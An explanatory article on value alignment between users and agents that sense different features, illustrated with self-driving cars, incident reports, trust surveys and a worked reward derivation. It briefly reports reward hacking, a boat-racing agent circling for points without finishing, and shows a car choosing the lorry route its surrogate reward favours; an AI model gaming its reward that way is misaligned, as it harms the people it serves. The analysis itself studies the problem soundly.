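# Value alignment between a user and an agent that senses different features

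## What is the gap between what a user and an agent sense?

User-agent value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to act in the interest of its *user*, the person it works for. The *agent* is a system, such as a household robot or a self-driving car, that senses its surroundings and chooses and carries out actions for the user. Research on the problem has often assumed that both parties describe the world in the same terms, so the only remaining task is to state the user's goal correctly. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, dropped that assumption. They considered a user who delegates to a machine with "a limited repertoire of percepts and actions" and asked what it would take for the user to trust it.

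A passenger riding to the airport cares about catching her flight, arriving unhurt and not feeling sick on the way, while the car measures speeds, distances and accelerations. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a freeway simulator in which only one car could learn. That car sensed its target speed, whether a lane change was safe, the gaps in front and behind, and the presence and relative speed of up to six neighbouring cars. These features did not include nausea or a flight's departure time. Real cars raise the same issue. Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, warns that a technically safe car can still put its passengers off by jerking to a stop or braking repeatedly.

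### Two descriptions of one world

The standard model of the ride starts from a *world state*, written *s*, which is everything that is true at a given moment, from the position of each car to the condition of the passenger's stomach. Neither party has access to all of it. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024), the person and the robot each receive their own observations of the same state through their own, possibly noisy, sensors. A single observation misses a great deal, so each party works from a history of observations. Each then condenses that history into a *representation*, a shorter description that keeps what seems to matter for the task. A representation consists of *features*, which are measurable aspects of the situation such as speed, distance or nausea.

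Shapiro and Gervasio write *x* for the situation as the agent perceives it and *y* for the corresponding situation in the user's terms. For the ride to the airport, the pieces look like this:

| | Passenger (user) | Car (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| World state | *s* | the same *s* |
| Observations | the view, the clock, motion felt in the seat | speeds, distances, accelerations |
| Representation | *y*: on time or late, safe or in danger, well or sick | *x*: gap to the car ahead, time to impact, difference from target speed |
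| Score | utility *U*(*y*) | reward *R*(*x*) |

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user. The *reward function* is the score that the agent maximises, and its inputs must be things the agent can represent. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) write that engineers usually apply a utility function to a state, while a reward function commonly scores a whole course of states and actions. For example, a car might receive a small penalty each time it brakes.

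Researchers disagree about what utility should be a function of. Baldassarre and colleagues make it a function of the user's own representation, which comes from what the user observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) makes the reward shared by person and machine a function of the world state, whether or not the person sees it. The second choice fits the passenger better. If the car passes within a hand's breadth of a lorry while she is asleep, the ride was bad by her own standards. So *y* is best read as the list of features she cares about, some of which she may never observe.

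Since nobody knows in advance how a ride will turn out, the passenger has to compare ways of driving by their *expected utility*: the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a perfect ride is worth 100 points to her, that lateness costs 30 and that sickness costs 80. Brisk driving makes her late one time in ten and sick three times in ten. Gentle driving makes her late six times in ten but sick only one time in twenty. The sums are then

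- brisk: 100 − (0.10 × 30) − (0.30 × 80) = 73
- gentle: 100 − (0.60 × 30) − (0.05 × 80) = 78

and she does better, by a little, with the gentle ride.

The car needs a rule for acting, called a *policy*. Emmons and colleagues define a policy as a map from everything a party has observed and done so far to its next action. For example, part of the car's policy might be "slow down when the gap ahead falls below thirty metres." Most of the difficulty arises because the only observations the policy can use are the car's own. If two situations produce identical readings, the policy has to treat them identically, however different they are for the person in the back seat.

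### Facts, concepts and weights

Suppose the passenger gets out of the car feeling ill. Several kinds of fault could have caused that ride, and fixing one would not fix the others.

The car may have had a *sensing gap*, meaning that it could not observe a fact that mattered. For example, suppose half of all passengers get carsick easily, half do not, and the car cannot tell them apart. Under brisk driving, 54% of the sensitive passengers and 6% of the hardy ones get sick; under gentle driving, the figures are 9% and 1%. These average out to the 30% and 5% used above. A car that could tell the two groups apart would drive the sensitive passengers gently, for an expected utility of 74.8, and the hardy ones briskly, for 92.2, an average of 83.5. A car that cannot tell them apart does best by driving everyone gently, for 78. It would lose these 5.5 points even if its reward matched the passengers'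 utility exactly.

Emmons and colleagues give an exact test for whether a machine has private information. It has none if some fixed function turns the person's observations into the machine's. The same test can be applied in reverse, because either side may sense something the other can't. A car and its passenger usually each have private information. No function converts the passenger's view from the back seat into the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind, and none converts that speed into the passenger's nausea.

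In other cases the car records the relevant data but has no concept for it. Suppose its cameras capture the painted line and the bicycle symbols at the edge of a street, but its software classifies the whole strip as "road". The car stops there to let the passenger out, and she opens her door into a cyclist. A better camera would not help, because the images already show the markings. The car and the passenger have a *representation gap*, a difference in how they organise what they observe into features or concepts.

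Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot's representation will fail to match the person's more often than not. They find it impractical for an agent to keep everything by working on raw observations, because it would need an enormous amount of varied data to pick out the right patterns, and people can supply only so much. A list of features written by hand will leave out something the user cares about, because no designer can foresee everything that might matter. Bobu and colleagues also propose a measure of how far apart the two representations are.

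The car may also register both lateness and discomfort, in the passenger's own terms, but weigh them differently than she does. This is a *difference of values*. If the car's reward deducts 60 points for lateness where she would deduct 30, brisk driving scores 70 and gentle driving 60, so the car drives briskly and she gets a ride worth 73 to her instead of one worth 78. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) gives an example in which self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' objective, based on speed and comfort, gives the autobahn 6 points and the beachfront 2, less a penalty when two cars take the same route. A passenger who would like to see the sea may be fully aware of both roads and both criteria and still prefer the beachfront. Shapiro and Gervasio created such differences deliberately by giving simulated cars the same driving skill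 but different reward functions. These included an "airport driver", penalised only for straying from its target speed, and a "goldfish driver", with an imaginary fishbowl for luggage, penalised for every kind of manoeuvre.

From the outside, these faults are easy to mistake for one another. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. It opens with the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who does not consider that the person may be unaware of the lane could conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. The researchers tested this with small mazes that had two goals and some blocks with passable notches. Some simulated walkers understood the notches, while others took every block for a solid wall. One program inferred the walkers' rewards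 from their routes, assuming that they all understood the notches. It concluded with high confidence that the walkers preferred the goal they visited most. But those who took every block for a solid wall preferred the other goal, which looked walled off to them in two mazes out of three. A second program estimated the walkers' concepts and rewards together and identified the preference correctly.

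The test somewhat favours that second program, because the simulated walkers planned in one of the ways it allowed for. But 100 human participants also judged the same routes, and their judgements were much closer to those of the program that considered concepts. People seem to make this correction without being told to. A machine that doesn't make it will wrongly report that two parties have different values when they only had different things in mind.

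This scheme leaves out two other kinds of failure: lack of skill and conflict among the people affected. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) classifies the fatal crashes of Tesla's Autopilot as failures of skill, because the system did not perform as its designers intended and better computer vision could make such crashes rarer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates misalignment of objectives from misalignment of information, much as this scheme does, but adds the question of whose interests count. For example, the passenger's ideal ride may not suit a cyclist or the company that runs the car. Assuming a single user removes this question, which makes the mathematics tractable but simplifies real situations.

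### When a measurement can stand in for a feeling

A car without a nausea sensor may still be able to avoid causing nausea. This depends on *conditional independence*, a relation among three quantities in which an observer who knows the first learns nothing more about the third from the second.

Suppose we have 80 brisk rides and 80 gentle ones, and we sort each group by whether the ride was jerky, which the car can calculate from its own accelerations.

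| | Jerky rides | Sick after a jerky ride | Smooth rides | Sick after a smooth ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 60 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Gentle | 10 | 4 | 70 | 0 |

Driving style alone is a good predictor of sickness, which occurs on 24 of the 80 brisk rides but only 4 of the 80 gentle ones. However, the rate is 40% among jerky rides and zero among smooth rides, for both driving styles. Sickness is therefore independent of driving style given jerkiness, meaning that driving style doesn't help predict sickness once we know whether a ride was jerky.

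If the car's driving affects the passenger's stomach only through jerkiness, the designer can protect her from nausea with a reward that penalises jerkiness by the right amount, even if nausea is not in the reward. Jerkiness is then a *surrogate feature*, one the agent can sense in place of one the user cares about. This fails if the car's choices also affect her stomach in some other way. Suppose the car can also pick a winding coast road, and that bends make people sick even when the ride is smooth. The choice of road then carries information about sickness that jerkiness does not capture, and a car that minimises jerkiness might take the coast road every time. Shapiro and Gervasio base their definition of alignment on this relation, requiring that the agent be able to affect the user's utility only through features that are also in its own reward.

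### What economists call the principal-agent problem

Economists have studied a version of this problem among people for decades. In a *principal-agent problem*, a principal hands a task to an agent who has interests of their own. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) gives the example of shareholders who only partly observe a chief executive's actions. In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström worked out how the shareholders should tie the executive's pay to whatever information they have about performance. Economists call hidden action *moral hazard*, as when a taxi driver takes the long way round with a passenger who doesn't know the city. They call it *adverse selection* when the agent's abilities or characteristics are hidden before the two parties strike a deal. Legal scholars now apply the same theory to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026)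 uses it, together with the common law of agency, to analyse AI agents that navigate the internet and run errands for people.

The classic remedy is a contract. Ideally, it would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that real contracts never do this because people cannot foresee every contingency or describe each one unambiguously, and courts cannot verify everything that happened. Sometimes the problem can be avoided if the agent pays a lump sum at the start and keeps all the proceeds, like a driver who rents a cab by the day and keeps the fares. This works for an agent who is indifferent to risk and can afford the payment. In general, the principal has to give something up to get the agent to make an effort.

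Shapiro and Shachter started from this theory and changed it in a way that makes the problem harder. The shareholders and the executive may know different things about the firm, but they would agree on what a profit is, whereas the user and the machine lack "a common problem frame". A bonus for avoiding nausea cannot influence a car that has no feature for nausea, because the bonus would depend on something missing from the car's description of the world. The agent also tends to be the one that lacks the important information. Shareholders worry about what the executive knows and they do not, but the passenger knows how she feels and the car cannot sense it.

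But the problem of motive is much easier with an artificial agent. A human agent already has wishes, so the principal can only offer inducements. LaCroix observes that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only an objective that somebody programmed. Its designer can therefore choose *R* directly, but must still find a score on *x*, the car's features, whose pursuit raises *U*(*y*), the passenger's utility. Shapiro and Shachter proved that such a score can always be found.

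Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept the contrast between human and artificial agents but think it holds only in part. When a machine runs on a stated reward that differs from what people value, the machine and the people have a conflict of interest, and success by one's measure leaves the other worse off. Their example is a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game with points as the reward. The program learned to score highly by circling through the same targets, and it never finished the race. They regard errors of this kind as routine and largely unavoidable. OpenAI's designers could at least see the boat, the targets and the finishing line, and could have written a reward that mentioned all three. The designer of the car has to write a reward for a passenger whose nausea the car cannot measure.

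## Why does the gap hold back trust and deployment?

Passengers have to agree to get into a driverless car before they can experience how it drives, and most Americans would rather not. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who said they would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

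One explanation, raised at a 2004 symposium on how people interact with autonomous systems, is that people avoid these systems because poor communication makes them seem risky. The proposed remedy is to give the agent a better representation of the user's interests, so that its choices don't have unintended effects. Designers could then, it was argued, build agents that provably act in their users' best interests. The more usual explanation is that people doubt the machine's skill, and will trust self-driving cars once they drive well enough and the law has settled who pays when they crash.

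The two explanations call for different solutions. If people are worried about the agent's skill, better sensors and a longer safety record should win them over. But if the communication argument is right, a passenger could reasonably hesitate to ride even in a car that never crashes, because nobody has told it that she has a flight to catch or gets carsick.

In this argument, the person should give the machine the missing information. A more familiar proposal is for the machine to explain itself to the person. In an example from the World Economic Forum's *Physical AI*, a passenger asks why the car slowed down and learns that a cyclist ahead signalled a lane change. The article predicts that such answers will build confidence but does not measure whether they do. Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab gave a reason they might in a 2017 MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, where he said that people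 trust what they can predict and that the carmaker understands the car's behaviour far better than the passenger does.

Rahwan counts skill and liability as obstacles in their own right. He also thinks people may overestimate the danger of dying in a self-driving car even if such cars are safer on average, much as many people fear flying although driving is far more dangerous. If he is right, a good safety record will not be enough to make people trust these cars.

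### What a car senses and what a passenger senses

Most *robotaxis*, or driverless taxis, combine several kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and also measures an object's speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Cameras record colour, lettering and light as pixels, which software must then sort into objects. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses all three, as Kothari notes in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*.

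| | Car | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | lidar, to within a few centimetres | a rough judgement by eye |
| Speed of other vehicles | radar, even in darkness or fog | a rough guess |
| Field of view | nearly all round at once, with blind spots close to the body | wherever she is looking |
| Signs, gestures, faces | camera images that software has to classify | usually understood at a glance |
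| Sound | microphones in some cars, mainly for sirens | shouts, a thud under the floor, a worried voice |
| Jolts and bends | accelerometers and wheel sensors | the inner ear and the pressure of the seat |
| Nausea, fear, being in a hurry | nothing | felt directly |

The car has better instruments than the passenger for most of what matters in avoiding a collision. It also reacts faster. A typical driver takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to engineers who reviewed the research on human reaction times for the crash investigation described below. The passenger has the advantage at the bottom of the table, where the car has no sensor, and in the middle, where both receive the signal but she understands more of it. For example, an accelerometer registers a thud under the floor as a vibration, while she takes it to mean that the car has hit something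 and that someone should get out and look.

### The woman under the Cruise car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The report allows an unusually close comparison between what happened and how the car's software interpreted it.

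| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | the woman was walking towards the junction | a pedestrian, correctly classified |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hit her | nothing about to enter the car's own path |
| −0.78 | she landed face down in the car's lane | an object it could not track accurately |
| −0.25 | the car was almost upon her | occupied space ahead, so it began to brake |
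| 0 | the front bumper hit her | a collision on the car's side |
| 0.23 | the left front wheel ran over her | a braking event |
| 1.8 | the car moved off with her underneath | a need to pull over |
| 3.8 | she resisted as the car dragged her | a traction event |
| 5.8 | the car was still dragging her | a mismatch between its wheels, which triggered a stop |

Exponent found no faulty sensors. But at the moment of impact, the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it. The car's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but after a side collision they required it to pull over to the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a better place to stop.

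The lidar's poor view was a sensing gap, but the car's other data contained plenty of evidence of the woman. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The wheel data also showed signs of her, first when she struggled and then when one wheel stopped turning in step with the others. The car finally stopped because the software treated this mismatch as a malfunction. The software's failure to combine the evidence and recognize a person under the car was a representation gap, and better lidar would have closed only part of it.

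Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who received the first report of the crash, could tell more about it than the car's software detected. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps." Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because she landed in the lane less than a second before the car reached her. But an attentive driver would have realised that there had been some kind of impact and, if unsure what she had hit, would have stopped to find out before driving on. The car's software also registered an impact, but it acted on a wrong identification instead of checking what the car had hit.

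California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Fortune (2023) reported that the chief executive resigned and that the company had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019. Cruise later admitted filing a false crash report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Its robotaxi business eventually closed (Humanoid Liability, *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown*).

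The case supports the communication argument less than it first seems to. Cruise's designers already knew that the car should not drag people. They had programmed it to respond to any collision with something other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. But the car could not work out where the woman it dragged was.

The suspension, on the other hand, had a lot to do with communication between people. The department complained that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. More than 100 employees had learned of it before the company met regulators the next morning. Cruise planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections spoiled the video in several of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. Regulators cannot ride in every car, so they depend on the company's reports of what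 its cars do. Once they stopped believing Cruise's reports, they had no good way to judge its cars.

### A cat and a school bus

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers. KitKat, a cat who lived in a nearby shop, sat in front of it briefly, then went underneath. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, describes security footage in which the cat stays near the front right tyre for about 25 seconds while a woman crouches beside the car and tries to get him away. She backs off a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drives away and runs over the cat, killing him.

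In its first statement, Waymo said that the cat had "darted" under the car as the car was pulling away. The company did not respond to a request for the car's video, so outsiders do not know what the car's sensors recorded. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that the car had no view of the space beneath it and no memory of what had gone there. She thinks a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under and understood that it was still there. Some Mission Local readers disagree, and one points out that a person in the driver's seat could not see the spot where the cat went under.

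A driver would almost certainly have noticed the woman, though, and she could have asked the driver to wait. The car's sensors may well have detected her too, as a pedestrian to avoid, and the car did avoid her. Her crouching by the wheel was the best available evidence that something was under the car, but only an observer who could guess why she was there could have used it. This is much closer to the situation in the 2004 argument, because the woman cared about something the car was not taking into account and had no way to tell it.

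The death led to an outcry and calls for tighter regulation, but it did not slow the company down. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers to and from San Francisco's airport a few months later. Mass Transit reported that in a poll of 1,077 registered voters in the city, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively, and most of the rest had mixed feelings.

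In a third case, the car and a person could communicate, but the answer sent was wrong. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 times in one autumn when Waymo cars illegally passed such buses. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts because it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

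The following month, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No". The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the error was not unique to machines. The car's software had flagged the right uncertainty, but the worker was a thousand miles away and judged the scene less accurately than anyone standing on the pavement could have.

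In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A CNN investigation found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but can get in the way of emergency crews (summarised in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). In many of these incidents, people had temporarily changed the rules with a stop arm, a barrier or an outstretched hand. Human drivers are used to working out what other people want from them, but a self-driving car can be poor at this even if it has an excellent record on ordinary roads.

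### What moves public opinion

Distrust of driverless taxis remains high despite their reported safety record. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer airbag deployments than human drivers, a figure that Kothari repeats. When YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis. At equal cost and convenience, 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9% a driverless one.

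Explaining the technology to the public does not seem to help much either. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* covers a 2026 survey by the research firm J.D. Power. The share of Americans who could correctly define "full automation" rose from 43% to 58% in two years, but the firm's trust index stayed at 39 out of 100. This counts against the hope that people will trust the cars once they understand them. It is little evidence for or against the 2004 argument, because a passenger who learns what full automation means has not told the car anything about herself.

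The reasons people give suggest that skill is the problem. In the J.D. Power survey, six in ten gave safety as their reason for staying out of driverless cars. But safety may not be the only reason. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, surveyed 2,081 Americans in March 2026, and 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, trust remained limited even when people were asked to suppose that the cars were completely safe. This is weak evidence, because people who doubt that a car is safe may find it hard to pretend otherwise.

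Other answers suggest that trust depends a lot on who the passenger is. The same group had earlier asked women whether they worried more about the safety of the technology or about harassment and assault by human drivers. Kothari reports that 56% of women in areas with a Waymo service worried more about the technology, compared with 69% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere. Someone sending a child across town alone needs to know more than how often the car crashes, and may also want to know what it would do if the child were ill or frightened.

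People who have ridden in a driverless car are more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't, and this is the strongest pattern in the surveys. Bishop reports that 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. In a survey of 8,567 people, the TBD National Center also found that experience predicted comfort better than anything else it examined.

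We cannot tell from the Pew figures whether riding in a driverless car reduces distrust. Only 5% of adults had ridden in one, and the comfortable riders, about 2% of the population, could easily be people who tried it because they already liked the idea. Comparing places avoids some of this difficulty, since few people choose where to live based on whether robotaxis are available. Kothari reports that 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chose its cities, and places like San Francisco and Austin may already have been friendlier to the technology.

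Reluctance has not stopped deployment either. According to Kothari, Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week by January 2026 and planned to enter 11 more cities that year. Companies can grow quickly by serving the minority who are willing to ride, but they have not yet won over the others. In Denver, where Waymo was preparing to launch, 58% of voters who had not tried an autonomous taxi said they were unlikely to, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026).

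### An experiment on values and trust

Surveys cannot separate a machine's skill from how accurately it represents what the user wants, because real cars differ in both. An experiment can hold one steady and vary the other. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with a computer game in which a soldier searches a series of buildings for threats. At each building, the player can spend time sending in an armoured robot first, or go straight in and lose health if there is a threat inside. A software agent recommends an option, and the player decides.

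The agent's recommendation depends on how it weighs health against time. In the version that Bhat and colleagues first ran as a simulation, an encounter without protection costs 10 points of health and deploying the robot costs 10 points of time. Let *w* be the weight on health, 1 − *w* the weight on time and *p* the probability of a threat. Going straight in has an expected cost of 10*wp*, and using the robot costs 10(1 − *w*). The robot is therefore worth using when

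*wp* > 1 − *w*.

An agent that weighs the two equally will never recommend the robot, because the chance of a threat, *p*, would have to exceed 1. A player who gives health a weight of 0.7 wants the robot whenever that chance is above about 43%. The player and the agent therefore agree at a building with a 30% chance of a threat and disagree at one with a 70% chance. This helps explain the simulation's main result, that a mismatch in values damaged trust only when the level of threat was high. When the threat is low enough, a user and an agent with quite different priorities would make the same choice, so the user has no occasion to notice the difference.

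Each simulated player's trust was based on a running count of successes, α, and failures, β, with average trust equal to α/(α + β). A recommendation counted as a success if it was at least as good as the alternative, judged by the player's own weights and by what turned out to be in the building. Suppose both counts start at 10, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2. Trust starts at 0.50. One good recommendation would raise it to 11/21, or 0.52, and a bad one would lower it to 10/22, or 0.45.

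Even when the player and the agent were both extremely cautious, and so fully agreed about values, trust was generally low. The agent recommended protection because it was the better choice given the odds, but the player judged the recommendation by its result. When the threat level was low, most buildings turned out to be empty, so the agent seemed timid.

Bhat and colleagues then tested 24 students at the University of Michigan. Each played three missions of 40 buildings, 23 of which contained threats, and rated their trust in the agent after every building. In one mission, the agent used fixed weights and assumed that the player shared them. In another, it estimated the player's weights from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own weights. In the third, it estimated the player's weights and adopted them. The students did not know which agent they had.

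| Average result | Fixed weights | Learned the player's weights but kept its own | Learned and adopted the player's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–100) | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Trust at the end (0–100) | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The agent that adopted the player's weights earned far more trust than the others. This is good evidence for part of the communication argument, because the task, the information and the reliability of the threat readings stayed the same throughout. A representation of the user's interests builds trust only if the agent acts on it. The agent in the middle column had an estimate of what the player cared about but gained almost no trust from it, presumably because the player could see no sign of it in the recommendations.

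The experiment was limited because its participants were few and young, and nobody was in danger. A more important limit for a car and its passenger is that the agent and the player already shared the same two features, health and time, and differed only in how they weighed them. An agent with no feature for health could not have learned how much weight to give it. Bhat and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Natarajan and colleagues found that people placed more trust in self-driving cars that kept adapting their driving style to the passenger's preferences, but driving style is also something the car can measure and control.

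### Trusting too much

The bottom row of the table should worry anyone whose goal is trust. Team performance was slightly higher with the adaptive agent, but the difference could be due to chance. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the players usually had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same in all three missions. The adaptive agent learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. The players found this agreeable and less tiring, and they thought they were performing better, although the scores did not confirm this.

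*Overtrust* means relying on a system for more than it can do. It is the opposite error to the reluctance that the surveys measure, and both can occur in the same population. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* covers an earlier American Automobile Association poll in which fear of self-driving cars had risen sharply. In the same poll, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without supervision. Those systems require an attentive driver, so these people misunderstood what the systems can do, and the product names probably encouraged the mistake.

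A gap in sensing makes this error easy to make. People tend to assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to others nearby, and they can easily assume the same of a car covered in sensors. A bystander who sees a child's ball roll under a robotaxi may suppose that the car has detected it. A passenger who has had 50 smooth rides may suppose that the car is monitoring her health, though she has never been ill in it and so has never tested this. Neither of them can check by looking at the car. In the Michigan case, it was the car's software that could not check what the human perceived, and it acted on the remote worker's "No" anyway.

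Whether a user should rely on the agent depends on what it can do and what it is trying to achieve, so a trust score, high or low, can't settle the question. The 2004 argument raised the possibility of proving that the agent acts in her interests. Such a proof would give her a reason to trust the car regardless of how she felt about it, but only if the car's actual sensors and actions met the proof's conditions.

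## Can an agent with different senses always be given a reward that serves the user?

Shapiro and Shachter proved that such a reward always exists, and their proof shows how to build one. Shapiro and Gervasio trace the result to Shapiro's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Value-Driven Agents* (2001), and say it holds "between any user and any agent". It therefore covers a car with no nausea sensor, and even a car with no sensors at all. The reward makes the car do the best for the passenger that its sensors and controls allow, but she may still feel unwell.

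### Structural and functional alignment

*Structural alignment* requires that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features in the agent's reward. Once we know those features, *x*, knowing the agent's action gives us no more information about *U*(*y*). This relation made jerkiness a good surrogate for nausea.

An agent has *functional alignment* when it always chooses the available action that the user would prefer it to choose.

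A structurally aligned car can still drive badly. Suppose its driving affects the passenger's stomach only through jolts, and its reward depends on jolts, but the designer has mistakenly given them a positive score, so the car seeks out potholes. Because the reward already depends on the right feature, the designer can fix it by changing the score, without adding any hardware. The proof follows the same order, first establishing structural alignment and then choosing reward values that produce functional alignment.

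*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives a later definition that is stricter about ties. A robot is exactly aligned with a human if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's. A reward of zero for everything fails this test because it makes every policy optimal, not just the human's favourite, so the robot would serve the human only by luck. The paper assumes that the human and the robot know the same features, an assumption that Shapiro and Shachter dropped, but its definition applies just as well without it.

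### How to set the reward

Shapiro and Gervasio give the recipe in a sentence: for each situation *x* that the agent perceives, set the reward equal to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation *y*. In symbols,

*R*(*x*) = E[*U*(*y*) given *x*].

They do not derive the result, but we can reconstruct the derivation from their definitions, and it is easiest to begin with numbers.

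Suppose the passenger's reward is −10 if she gets nauseous and 0 otherwise. The car cannot sense nausea, but it can tell a smooth ride from a rough one. The chance of nausea is 0.1 on a smooth ride and 0.6 on a rough one, so the recipe gives *R*(smooth) = −1 and *R*(rough) = −6. The car can take the motorway, which has a 0.9 chance of being smooth, or a back road, which has a 0.5 chance.

| | Expected reward | Chance of nausea | Expected utility |
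|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 | −1.5 |
| Back road | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−6) = −3.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 | −3.5 |

The car can work out the expected rewards without any concept of nausea. These equal the passenger's expected utilities, so the car takes the motorway, as she would want.

The match holds for any action *a*, as long as the agent is structurally aligned. Writing Σ for a sum over all the possible values of *x*, we have

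- E[*R*(*x*) given *a*] = Σ P(*x* given *a*) × E[*U*(*y*) given *x*]
- = Σ P(*x* given *a*) × E[*U*(*y*) given *x* and *a*]
- = E[*U*(*y*) given *a*].

The top line is the formula for an average, with the recipe in place of *R*(*x*). The middle line follows from structural alignment, because once we know *x*, learning the action does not change what we expect for the user. The bottom line follows because we can compute an overall average from group averages weighted by group size, as a school could compute its pupils' average height from the average in each class.

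Expected reward therefore equals expected utility for every action. The agent and the user rank the actions in the same order, with the same ties, so any action that maximises expected reward also maximises expected utility.

Medical statisticians use the same reasoning when they can't wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life. They look for a *surrogate outcome*, such as an early test result, that can stand in for survival. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains the standard Prentice proposed in 1989, that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reviews a method by Athey and colleagues that replaces the long-term outcome with its expected value given the surrogates, which is what the recipe does with *U*.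 But a statistician uses this number to estimate what a treatment did, while the car uses it to decide what to do next, so the car will seek out whatever scores well, including situations where the number is wrong.

### The diesel lorry

Now the car can also follow a diesel lorry. The lorry keeps a steady speed, so the ride is always smooth, but its exhaust gets into the car and the chance of nausea is 0.5.

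| | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Back road | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Behind the lorry | −1 | −5 |

The car follows the lorry, which is the worst of the three options for the passenger. Structural alignment has failed because the car can now affect her stomach through the exhaust as well as through the road. Among smooth rides, the chance of nausea is 0.1 on the other routes and 0.5 behind the lorry, so knowing the action still helps us predict her utility after we know the ride was smooth.

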